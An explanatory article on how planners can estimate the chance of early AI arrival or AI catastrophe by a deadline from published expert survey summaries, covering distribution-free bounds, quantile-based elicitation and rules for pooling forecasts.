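# Estimating tail probabilities from expert summaries of AI timelines and AI risk

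## What a tail probability is and why expert summaries leave it open

Researchers ask experts when artificial intelligence (AI) will match people at most kinds of work, or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, and usually publish just a typical year or percentage, sometimes with a measure of spread. Planners often need a different number. Suppose a government office is deciding, in late 2026, whether to start on a safeguard that takes several years to build. The office wants to know the chance that AI of a certain capability arrives by the end of 2031, but it has only a published forecast that gives even odds of arrival by 2050. That forecast is compatible with any chance of arrival by the end of 2031 from almost zero to nearly one in two.

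The missing number is a tail probability. How precisely a planner can estimate it depends on which numbers the experts gave and what the planner is willing to assume about the rest of the distribution.

### The terms

The arrival time is the number of years from now until a stated milestone. Nobody knows it, so a forecaster's view of it is a *distribution*, which assigns a probability to every possible arrival time, totaling 100%. For example, a forecaster who gives even odds to human-level AI arriving in exactly 10 years or exactly 40 has a complete, though crude, distribution.

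The *cumulative probability* at a date is the probability that human-level AI arrives by that date. If someone sees a 25% chance of it arriving by 2039, their cumulative probability at 2039 is 25%. A *quantile* is the date by which the cumulative probability reaches a given level, so 2039 is this person's 25% quantile. The 50% quantile is the median.

The *mean* is the average of the possible arrival times, each weighted by its probability. For the 10-or-40 forecaster it is 25 years, even though this forecaster rules out arrival then. The *standard deviation* measures spread and is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Both dates lie 15 years from the mean, so the standard deviation is 15 years. A *tail probability* is the probability that an uncertain quantity falls beyond a threshold far from its centre. With a mean of 25 years, arrival within 5 years is in the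 early tail, and the 10-or-40 forecaster gives it a probability of zero.

A colleague might put 28.125% on arrival in 5 years, 43.75% on 25 years and 28.125% on 45 years. This distribution is symmetrical around 25, so the mean is again 25. The squared distances from the mean are 400, 0 and 400, so the variance is 0.5625 × 400 = 225 and the standard deviation is 15. The colleague therefore has the same mean and standard deviation as the 10-or-40 forecaster, but gives a 28% chance of arrival within five years rather than zero. A reader who is given only the mean and standard deviation cannot tell which forecast they describe.

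### A range or a curve

One response is to report the full range of probabilities that the summaries permit. Across all distributions with a mean of 25 years and a standard deviation of 15, the chance of arrival within five years ranges from 0% to 36%. The upper figure comes from Cantelli's bound, the smallest upper limit that a mean and a standard deviation allow. Such a range is called a *distribution-free bound* because it holds for any shape the expert had in mind, provided the mean and the standard deviation are right, but it is wide.

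The other response is to assume a shape. The planner picks a family of curves, finds the member with the expert's mean and standard deviation, called the *fitted curve*, and reads the tail probability off it. For a mean of 25 years and a standard deviation of 15, a gamma curve gives about 2.9% for arrival within five years, and a lognormal curve gives about 0.4%. Both curves have a single hump and a long tail of late dates, and most people looking at them on a chart would have trouble saying why one should be preferred. Yet their answers differ by a factor of more than six, and that difference comes from the planner's choice of family, not from anything the expert said.

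Adamczewski (2024) makes this point in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 round of a long-running survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Respondents typed three pairs of years and probabilities into text boxes, and the analysts then drew a full curve through each person's three points. The respondents never saw those curves. He writes that any such curve adds assumptions that were not in the data. He still fits curves, because without them an analyst cannot estimate the probability for a year nobody asked about, or combine answers to questions that used different years.

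The office can decide without choosing a curve if even the top of the range is too low to justify the safeguard, or if the bottom is already high enough. But if the decision depends on whether the chance is 1% or 10%, a range of 0% to 36% doesn't help much, and the office will have to make a further assumption, such as the shape of the curve, or ask the experts for more information.

### What current surveys publish

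Surveys usually publish quantiles for the arrival time rather than a mean and standard deviation. This makes sense because a forecaster who thinks the milestone may never arrive has no finite mean arrival time, but can still give a meaningful early quantile.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record). The survey defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such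 a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% probability by 2039 and a 75% probability by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The years apply only to futures in which the panel reaches agreement before 2100. If the office treats the experts' figures as one person's view, it has to multiply the probabilities by 80%, so the 25% by 2039 becomes 20%. The years also refer to the panel's agreement, which could come some time after the system does. After criticism on this point, the institute reworded an earlier result in its report and in the forum post *Introducing LEAP* to present the number as a forecast of what panelists will say instead of a plain probability.

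None of these figures is for 2031. Cumulative probability cannot fall over time, so the chance of arrival by 2031 is somewhere between zero and the chance by 2039, which is 25% under the condition and 20% without it. Within that range, the estimate again depends on the curve. Under the condition, spreading the 25% evenly over the thirteen years from 2026 to 2039 gives about a 10% chance of arrival by 2031, while a lognormal curve through the 2039 and 2050 points gives about 4%.

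The newest round of the AI Impacts survey leaves more open. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. "High-level machine intelligence" is the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the survey, gives 2042 as the year by which the researchers see a 50% chance of reaching that milestone. For the automation of every occupation, which sounds nearly the same, the 50% year is 2098. Portfolio gives no 10% year for either milestone, and a 50% year alone is consistent with any probability from 0% to 50% for an earlier date.

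More points on each curve are public for the previous survey round. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 10% chance that machines will outperform humans at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For all occupations, the corresponding years are 2037 and 2116. Adamczewski, who reran their method on the same data, also lists the 20% and 80% years as 2031 and 2110 for all tasks, and 2051 and 2843 for all occupations. The table shows the range of probabilities that each set of published points allows for the end of 2031, using only the fact that cumulative probability never falls.

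| Forecast | Published points | Permitted chance of arrival by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, AGI (if agreed before 2100) | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 | 0% to 25% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, AGI (same condition) | 50% by 2047 | 0% to 50% |
| Portfolio on the 2024 survey, all tasks | 50% by 2042 | 0% to 50% |
| Portfolio on the 2024 survey, all occupations | 50% by 2098 | 0% to 50% |
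| Grace and colleagues and Adamczewski, all tasks | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2031, 50% by 2047, 80% by 2110 | about 20% |
| Grace and colleagues and Adamczewski, all occupations | 10% by 2037, 20% by 2051, 50% by 2116, 80% by 2843 | 0% to 10% |

An early quantile is far more useful to the office than a median. The 2023 occupations forecast gives a probability of at most 10% by 2031, because its 10% year is later than that. The tasks forecast reaches 20% in 2031, the office's deadline, so it gives the probability the office needs, about 20%. Both forecasts come from the same survey, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap between the two milestones.

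The 20% describes what the researchers thought in 2023. Someone in late 2026 who knows that the milestone has not yet arrived has to remove whatever probability the forecast had placed on the years already gone. If nearly all of the 10% by 2027 fell in those years, the chance of arrival by 2031 drops to about 11%. The 20% is also an estimate from fitted curves, which Grace and colleagues produced by fitting a gamma curve to each respondent's three points and averaging the results.

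The raw answers that Adamczewski tabulates don't settle it either. AI Impacts asked some researchers for the number of years until the chance of high-level machine intelligence reaches 10%. Their median answer was five years, so at least half of them put the chance at 10% or more within five years. It asked others for the chance within ten years. Their median answer was 10%, so at least half of them put the chance at 10% or less within ten years, and therefore also within five. A planner's estimate depends a good deal on which group they use, although the groups differ only in how the question was worded.

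A change in the median is not a reliable guide to a change in the tail. On the occupations question, Grace and colleagues found that between 2016 and 2023 the 50% estimates moved earlier while the 10% estimates moved later, narrowing the gap between them. Anyone following the median alone would have got the direction of the early tail wrong. Portfolio reports that the 50% year for all tasks moved from 2047 to 2042 between the last two rounds. The chance of very early arrival may also have risen, but the shift in the median is not enough to show that it did.

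A newer poll, which the news site Cybernews ran among 103 researchers in early October 2026, doesn't give the probability the office wants. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The total, 66%, is the share of respondents who place AGI within five years, not the probability that it arrives by then. A researcher who thinks arrival within five years is 55% likely can give the same answer as one who is certain of it, and the results don't distinguish between them. The sample is also small, and the definition of AGI (a broad range of intellectual tasks, at the level of a well-trained person or better) is looser than the Forecasting Research Institute's.

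Some prominent forecasters have also changed their forecasts since the surveys closed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, who now expects an "intelligence explosion", a rapid loop of AI improving AI, in 2027. The magazine describes a November report by the research group METR as the most influential new evidence. METR concluded that AI development at the company Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, but Anthropic redacted the most important data. This is some reason to doubt the dates that researchers gave in December 2024, but the newer forecasts can't replace them, because a single year, or a phrase such as "reasonable chance", constrains the five-year probability even less than a median does.

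### Questions about dates and questions about catastrophe

A timeline question is about when something will happen, but for a risk question each expert gives a single probability that it will happen at all, with no years attached. AI Impacts asked for the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. Portfolio reports that the mean answer in the 2024 round was 18.3% and the median was 10%. Both figures summarize how answers varied across researchers, whereas the mean of 25 years in the example above summarized one forecaster's own uncertainty about a date.

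Headlines tend to report the share of researchers whose estimates reach some threshold. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of the researchers gave the outcome at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave it at least a 25% chance. Neither share is the probability of a catastrophe. Individual answers to the extinction question in the 2023 round ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which compares them with language models' answers.

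A risk figure becomes a tail problem when a planner puts a deadline on it. A 10% chance of catastrophe with no time limit is compatible with anything from 0% to 10% over the next five years. AI Impacts has also asked a version of the question limited to the next 100 years, and its *FAQ* points out that someone who gives 5% within 100 years must give at least 5% for all time. This inference works only from the shorter period to the longer, but the planner needs to get from the longer period to the shorter.

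Some researchers do set a near deadline. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and revise after seeing how others reasoned. The 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The study defines catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. An office worried about harm on that scale has nearly the number it needs. But extinction is far worse than a US$100 billion loss, so the probability of catastrophe gives only an upper bound on the probability of extinction.

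Individual statements are even harder to compare. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, collects several estimates of the chance of human extinction. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put it above 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50% and named no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. For a five-year horizon, Irving's figure is consistent with anything from 0% to about 50%. Hubinger's is consistent with any probability, because "above 10%" has no upper limit and all of the risk could fall in the second half of the decade. Williams's implies at least 70% within five years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, and it can't be converted into an overall chance without knowing how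 likely he thinks that condition is.

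## Choosing which summaries to ask experts for

An office that questions experts directly can choose which summaries to ask for, instead of relying on those a survey has published. It could ask each expert for the mean and standard deviation of the arrival time, for three quantiles (such as the years by which the chance of arrival reaches 10%, 50% and 90%), or for the chance of arrival by a given date, such as the end of 2031. These questions differ in how hard they are for experts to answer and in how much the answers reveal about the probability of early arrival.

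### Why a mean is hard to state

AI can't arrive earlier than today but could arrive centuries from now, so forecasts are usually skewed, with late dates much further from the median than early ones. Eli Lifland's forecast in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is typical. Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, sees a 10% chance that AI fully automates coding by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. His 10% date is five years before his median, but his 90% date is more than fifty years after it.

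To turn this forecast into a mean, Lifland would have to decide where to put the last 10% of the probability. Suppose he puts it all in 2100 and the rest at the midpoints between his dates, counting from the start of 2026. The mean and standard deviation are then both about 22 years. If he puts the last 10% in 2500 instead, the mean rises to 62 years and the standard deviation to 138. The probabilities before 2085 are the same in both cases, so an office with a 2031 deadline learns nothing from the change in either summary.

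Few people have a considered view on whether a very late arrival means 2100 or 2500, but the mean depends on the answer, and the standard deviation depends on it even more. To give a 10% quantile, an expert only has to find the year by which arrival seems as likely as drawing one particular ball out of ten, and can ignore how the other 90% of the probability is spread over later dates.

Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts are skewed in the same way. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) describes Kokotajlo's distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that such AI will arrive by then. His 10th percentile is 2027, his median is 2030, and his 90th percentile is after 2050.

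The range is even wider for superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly everything cognitive. A reader's comment under Ord's essay gives Kokotajlo's 10% and 90% years as 2027 and 2195. The midpoint, 2111, would be a very misleading summary of his view. A symmetrical bell curve through the same two points would put almost 10% of its probability before 2026. The forecasters have since revised their numbers, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the new timelines as slightly shorter.

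An expert asked for an "average" or "expected date" may well give the median or the most likely year instead, and the office would have no way to tell. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists several newspapers that made a similar mistake, comparing the group's old most likely year with a newer median, or with a model's output when every input is set to its median. That output can differ a good deal from the median of the model's simulations. Asking for "the year by which you think the chance is 50%" leaves less room for confusion than asking for "your central estimate".

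A mean and a standard deviation are poor summaries to ask an expert for when the quantity is an open-ended date. They are still usable when they come from someone else's forecast or from a simulation that computes them exactly. They also make sense for a quantity with a firm upper limit, because the top few percent of the distribution can't extend past it.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers with very similar questions, and the 2023 round is a good test of how people answer them. Grace and colleagues invited people who had published peer-reviewed research in the previous year at six leading AI venues. To keep the survey short, they gave many questions to random subsets of the 2,778 respondents. They received 1,714 usable forecasts for the question about all tasks and 774 for the one about all occupations.

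Every question about timing came in two wordings. Half of the respondents got the *fixed-probabilities* wording, which asked for quantiles. They estimated the number of years until the chance of the milestone reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half got the *fixed-years* wording and estimated the chance of the milestone within each of three horizons. The horizons were 10, 20 and 40 years for all tasks, and 10, 20 and 50 years for all occupations. Each person kept the same wording throughout the survey to avoid confusion.

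Adamczewski tabulates the raw answers to the fixed-probabilities wording, before any curve fitting. The answers are in years from the survey date. The 15th percentile is the value that 15% of the answers were at or below.

| Milestone and chance | 15th percentile | Median answer | 85th percentile | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, 10% | 2 | 5 | 20 | 41.2 |
| All tasks, 50% | 7 | 20 | 50 | 1,310 |
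| All tasks, 90% | 15 | 50 | 100 | 457,000 |
| All occupations, 10% | 10 | 40 | 100 | 508,000 |
| All occupations, 50% | 20 | 70 | 200 | 784,000 |
| All occupations, 90% | 35 | 100 | 500 | 1,010,000 |

The typical researcher expected a 10% chance that machines could do every occupation within 40 years, but the mean answer was about 508,000 years. If half of the 774 respondents got this wording, their answers add up to roughly 200 million years. A single answer of 200 million years could therefore produce this mean even if the other 386 respondents all answered sensibly.

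These averages are across people, not within one forecast like Lifland's, but both kinds have the same weakness. Years can't be negative but have no upper limit, so very large values can dominate the average even if they come from only a few respondents, or from a few percent of one respondent's probability. The medians in the table would barely move if someone changed 200 million to 200.

Probabilities must lie between 0% and 100%, so no single respondent can push the combined estimate outside that range. The choice between the mean and the median still matters, though. When the researchers estimated the chance of full automation of all occupations within ten years, the mean answer was 6.0% and the median was 0%.

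### Two ways to change the answer

Experts can give very different timelines depending on whether they are asked for quantiles or for probabilities by fixed dates, even though both describe the same curve. A researcher who thinks there is a 50% chance within 20 years should answer "20 years" when given the 50%, and "50%" when given the 20 years. But Grace and colleagues found that the year with a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans at all tasks was 17 years away among respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years, and 34 years away among those who were given years and asked for probabilities.

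The gap also appears for narrower milestones. Adamczewski finds that respondents asked for the chance that the job of a retail salesperson would be automated by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. Among those asked for the year when that chance would reach 50%, 2043 was at the 85th percentile of answers, so most named an earlier year. The same pattern appeared in earlier rounds. Grace and colleagues don't know which wording is more accurate and give the two equal weight.

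The milestone's description makes an even bigger difference. The 50% year is 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, although a machine that can do every task should already be able to do every job.

Grace and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the gap. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The occupations question came after respondents had been asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and asked to name a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking through specific cases may have made them more cautious. Some may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although they were asked to consider only feasibility.

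The raw medians show how the two effects combine. Each entry is the median estimate of how many years it will take for the chance to reach the stated level.

| Milestone and chance | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, 10% | 5 | 10 |
| All tasks, 50% | 20 | 40 |
| All occupations, 10% | 40 | 50 |
| All occupations, 50% | 70 | more than 50 |

For an office worried about early arrival, the 10% rows matter most, and their answers range from 5 to 50 years. Most of that range comes from how the milestone is described. Asking about occupations instead of tasks multiplies the number of years by five or eight, depending on the wording, while asking about fixed years instead of fixed probabilities at most doubles it.

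Adamczewski responds by pooling the two milestones into one forecast, since he regards them as two framings of the same question. He worries that readers will otherwise pick whichever result suits them. As some evidence for this, of seven papers he found that cited either result from the 2023 survey, six gave only the tasks figure and one gave both.

Pooling is reasonable for a headline but less helpful for the office, which is preparing for a particular capability. If its safeguard is meant for AI that can do remote technical work, a forecast that mixes in surgery and truck driving will give too late a date. The office is better off asking experts about the capability itself, even if nobody has asked about exactly that before.

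Forecasts also need clearly stated conditions. The *AI 2027* forecasters had implied in their supporting documents that they allowed for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that they hadn't thought much about this and that some of them were assuming no such slowdowns. Their forecasts now apply only if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Treating such a forecast as unconditional overstates the chance of early arrival, by an amount that depends on how likely a slowdown is.

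### Asking about the deadline itself

A great advantage of a probability at a fixed date is that the office can use it without fitting a curve. Ord gives his own forecast for transformative AI, loosely AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 10% and 90% points are 3 and 100 years away. These numbers alone are consistent with any probability from 10% to 50% for arrival within five years. Ord also gives the five-year probability, about 1 in 5, because he was deciding whether to write a book, which he thinks needs about five years to have a real impact.

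However, one such answer gives little information about other dates. If the safeguard is delayed and the office needs a figure for 2033, it has to ask the experts again or guess the shape of the curve. A fixed number of years also ends on a different calendar date in each survey, which makes rounds harder to compare.

The median answer of 0% for all occupations within ten years is hard to take literally, since it would mean the event is impossible. Some respondents who answered 0% may have meant "well under 1%" and rounded down. An office that would act on a chance of 1 in 200 needs to distinguish that from 1 in 10,000, so it should invite answers in the form "1 in how many" whenever the chance is below a few percent.

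Three quantiles are more flexible. They fix the curve at three points, although not every family of curves can pass through all three, and they show skew, which a mean and a standard deviation do not. For an early deadline, however, even the lowest quantile may fall after the deadline, and it then gives only an upper limit on the probability that the event happens in time. The office could also ask for a 1% year, but most people would probably find it harder to judge than the 10% year.

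### The four-step interval question

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use another format in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They break a cyberattack into parts, such as the number of attackers, the chance that each step succeeds and the damage from a successful attack. Experts estimate each part for AI systems of increasing ability. A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if a given coding problem were the hardest its AI system could solve.

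For each estimate, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between the two ends. The format comes from the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which experts answer alone, discuss their answers and revise them, and analysts then combine the results. Murray and colleagues ask for these four answers to reduce overconfidence. To name a highest plausible value, an expert has to consider how the best guess could be too low, and the confidence level lets the expert say that the range is only 60% likely to contain the answer.

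A range with a confidence level doesn't determine the tail probabilities. Suppose an expert is 70% confident that AI will arrive in 5 to 40 years. The remaining 30% lies outside the range, but the expert hasn't said how it divides between the two sides, so the chance of arrival within five years could be anything from 0% to 30%. Analysts might split the remainder evenly and use 15%, but there is no particular reason to expect an even split for a skewed quantity. Asking the expert one more question, how much of the 30% falls before the lower end, turns that end into a quantile.

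Murray and colleagues also note that their intervals cover the expert's uncertainty about an average but not how much individual outcomes vary. An expert might be confident that the average attack costs between $1 million and $5 million without saying how likely it is that one attack costs $1 billion. Murray and colleagues expect their method to understate the total risk when extreme outcomes account for much of the harm, and they recommend modelling tail risks separately.

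Experts can misunderstand even a simple request, as happened in an earlier pilot by some of the same researchers. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts for a single probability, with no interval, that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware with the help of an AI system, given the hardest task that system could solve. The experts had a baseline of 25% for a group without AI, written materials on each task, and a chance to discuss and revise their answers. Seven answered every question. The researchers had to discard two experts' responses because conversations after the workshop confirmed that they had misinterpreted what was being asked.

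The later protocol adds practice exercises, more careful phrasing, and experienced forecasters who question the experts about their reasoning. Under this protocol, a single risk model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work. The office has only one date to ask about, so it could find time for most of these precautions.

### An order of questions

For a decision that depends on arrival by the end of 2031, the office could proceed as follows.

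1. Describe the milestone and the conditions. Say whether the date is when the system exists or when people agree that it does, and whether the forecast should allow for regulation or a deliberate pause. Have the expert describe a case that would count and one that would not.
2. Ask for the chance of arrival by the end of 2031, in the form "1 in how many" if it is small.
3. Ask for the earliest and latest plausible years, then for the chance of arrival before the first and the chance of arrival after the second, counting "never" as after.
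4. Ask for the year by which the chance reaches 10%, and then the year by which it reaches 50%.
5. Put the answers side by side, point out any that conflict, and let the expert change them.

The second question comes early so that the expert doesn't work backwards from a median. The fourth covers the same curve in reverse, by fixing a probability and asking for the year. If an expert gives a 4% chance by the end of 2031 and then names 2030 as the 10% year, one of the two answers has to change, and the expert can judge which better than an analyst can. AI Impacts gave each respondent only one of the two wordings, so its results can't show how people resolve such a conflict, or whether this order works better than another.

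When the office knows what chance would justify the safeguard, it can ask about that level instead of 10%. If it would start work at anything above 5%, it should start by the estimate of an expert whose 5% year is 2029, and it can wait by the estimate of one whose 5% year is 2045. The office doesn't need the exact probability for 2031 in either case. It can use the same approach for catastrophe, asking for the chance of the harm by the end of 2031 as the second question. An expert who has only given a lifetime figure will then have to say how much of it falls before the deadline.

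## Separating one expert's uncertainty from disagreement between experts

When the office combines answers from several experts, it could confuse three kinds of spread. One expert may be unsure whether AI will arrive in 5 years or 50. Several experts may each be fairly sure of a date but name different ones. On a risk question, experts may give probabilities of catastrophe anywhere from 0% to 100%. Reports tend to show all three the same way, as a range around a central figure.

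### Three kinds of spread

Within-expert uncertainty is the spread of one person's distribution over arrival times. It is large in Lifland's forecast for automated coding, where the 10% date is 2027 and the 90% date is 2085.

Between-expert disagreement is the spread of experts' central estimates. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, some researchers estimated how many years it would take for AI to have a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks. The 15th percentile of their answers was 7 years and the 85th was 50 years, so about 70% of the answers lay in that range. This doesn't mean AI has a 70% chance of arriving between 7 and 50 years from the survey, because even a researcher who answered 50 years gave a 50% chance that it would arrive sooner.

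Adamczewski recommends publishing both kinds of spread. In his summary of the survey, which merges the tasks and occupations questions, the combined forecast gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The gap between those years reflects uncertainty about the date. He also reports that the middle half of the researchers gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for full automation by 2048, which shows how much they disagreed.

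Like the spread of stated dates, the spread of stated catastrophe probabilities is a spread across people. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, the mean answer to the extinction question was 18.3%. At most 36.6% of the researchers can have answered 50% or more, because a larger group would have pulled the mean above 18.3% even if everyone else had said zero. This limit applies to the share of researchers who gave such answers, not to the probability of catastrophe. If every researcher had answered exactly 18.3%, that share would be zero, but the group's average probability of catastrophe would be the same.

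### Adding the two variances

Suppose the office has forecasts from two experts, and a simulation has computed the exact mean and standard deviation of each. Expert A's arrival time has a mean of 15 years and a standard deviation of 5. Expert B's has a mean of 35 years and a standard deviation of 15. The office has no reason to trust one expert more than the other.

One way to combine A's and B's distributions is the *linear pool*, which averages their probabilities of arrival by each date. If A gave 4% for the next five years and B gave 1%, the pool would give 2.5%. This is equivalent to tossing a fair coin to choose an expert, then drawing an arrival time from that expert's distribution.

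The law of total variance gives the pool's spread:

variance of the pool = average of the experts' variances + variance of the experts' means

The variances are 25 for A and 225 for B, which average 125. The means of 15 and 35 are each 10 years from their midpoint of 25, so the variance of the means is 100. Adding the two gives the pool a variance of 225, so it has a mean of 25 years and a standard deviation of 15. The 10-or-40 forecaster has the same mean and standard deviation, so given only these two numbers, the chance of arrival within five years could again be anything from 0% to 36%.

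Averaging the two standard deviations gives 10 years instead of 15 because it leaves out the disagreement between A and B. Taking the standard deviation of their central estimates also gives 10 years, since it leaves out each expert's own uncertainty.

Asking more people doesn't solve the problem. If a hundred experts were divided evenly between A's forecast and B's, the standard error of their average central estimate would be only 1 year, but the pool's standard deviation would still be 15 years. The standard error measures how precisely the office knows the average opinion of such experts, not how precisely it knows when AI will arrive.

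These results depend on the weights. If the office trusted A more and gave A's forecast 70% of the weight, the mean would fall to 21 years. The average variance would be 85 and the variance of the means would be 84, for a total of 169 and a standard deviation of 13.

### What the expert panel found

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, which later supplied the AGI forecasts for 2050 and 2047, gives some idea of how large the two parts are in practice. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes the panel's design and first three surveys. The institute started the panel in June 2025 and surveys it monthly. The 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and people who work on AI policy. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explained their forecasts in writing. On many of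 the questions about quantities, they gave a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile.

The median expert's central estimate was that generative AI will assist 18% of US work hours in 2030, and the median 25th percentile was 9%. The typical expert thus saw a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%, which reflects that expert's own uncertainty. Experts disagreed very widely about how much of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040 will come from drugs discovered with AI. A quarter of them expected most of it to, while another quarter expected less than 10%.

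The experts also gave probabilities that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. The median answer was 60%, but a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and a quarter gave less than 30%.

Murphy and colleagues combined the experts' distributions on each question and measured how much of the total variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and how much from disagreement between experts. Across all the questions that let experts express uncertainty, the shares were 49% and 51%. The shares in the two-expert example are similar, at 56% and 44%.

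The 49% figure depends on some assumptions, since three percentiles don't determine a forecaster's variance. It also averages over questions on topics such as electricity use and test scores, and the split for arrival dates could be different. Still, it suggests that a report showing only the range of central estimates may leave out about half of the variation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a later, fourth survey of the panel, on AI's effects on AI research and on technology companies.

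The panel result that the institute later reworded had presented a share of experts as a probability. The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each one as the best match at the end of that year. Murphy and colleagues reported the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. But an expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will. Only the second expert thinks the rapid scenario could win a majority.

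In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the forum writer titotal argues that many respondents probably misread the question too, given how long and complicated it was. If so, nobody can tell what the 23% measures. titotal recommends asking directly for the probability of each scenario and adding separate questions that the institute can score later. The institute maintains that the error doesn't affect its major findings.

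### Rules for combining experts

The linear pool is one of several rules in use. It averages the heights of the experts' cumulative probability curves at each date, and Adamczewski calls such rules vertical. Horizontal rules combine the years in which the curves reach a given height. When experts disagree a lot, different rules can produce very different early tails.

#### The geometric mean of odds

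A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. To combine two experts' probabilities, this rule multiplies their odds, takes the square root, and converts the result back into a probability.

Adamczewski shows the effect with a pair of forecasts, 1% and 10%. The linear pool gives 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2%. If the 1% forecast changes to 0.1%, the linear pool falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to about 1.0%. A forecast of 1 in 1,000 is a much stronger claim than a forecast of 1 in 100, and the linear pool gives almost no weight to the difference.

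Whether that is a fault depends on how far the office trusts very low numbers. If an expert has good evidence for 0.1%, mostly ignoring that answer wastes the evidence. But if the expert was rounding or overconfident, the geometric mean of odds lets one careless answer pull down the combined estimate. A single answer of 0% makes the result 0%, whatever the other experts gave.

For this reason Adamczewski couldn't apply the rule to the AI Impacts data. In almost every year, many respondents' fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0% or 100%. An analyst can replace extreme values with milder ones, for example by raising everything below 1% to 1%, but the result then depends heavily on the cut-off. He found that the linear pool roughly matches the geometric mean of odds when forecasts below 10% count as 10% and those above 90% count as 90%. He thinks this discards a lot of information. That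 concern is reasonable for an office with a 2031 deadline, because many of the probabilities it has to combine are below 10%.

#### The median

The median is easy to explain, and a few strange answers don't easily distort it. In the AI Impacts data, however, it gives noticeably lower probabilities than the mean, especially at early dates. The table shows Adamczewski's tabulation of the raw answers from researchers who were given fixed years.

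| Milestone and horizon | Mean probability | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, 10 years | 18.3% | 10% |
| All tasks, 20 years | 34.7% | 30% |
| All tasks, 40 years | 54.6% | 50% |
| All occupations, 10 years | 6.0% | 0% |
| All occupations, 20 years | 12.3% | 2% |
| All occupations, 50 years | 24.7% | 10% |

Adamczewski fits curves to the answers and finds that, for every milestone he examines, the median probability starts below the mean and later overtakes it, so the median gives a more confident forecast. For the automation of all occupations by 2040 or 2060, most researchers give very low probabilities and a minority give high ones, which pull up the mean. For 2080 and 2100, one large group gives probabilities near 0% and another gives probabilities near 100%.

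A median can leave out a minority view that a planner needs to know about. Suppose three experts give 0% for arrival within five years and two give 40%. The median is 0% and the mean is 16%. An office that used the median would not prepare for early arrival, even though two of its five advisers put the chance at 40%.

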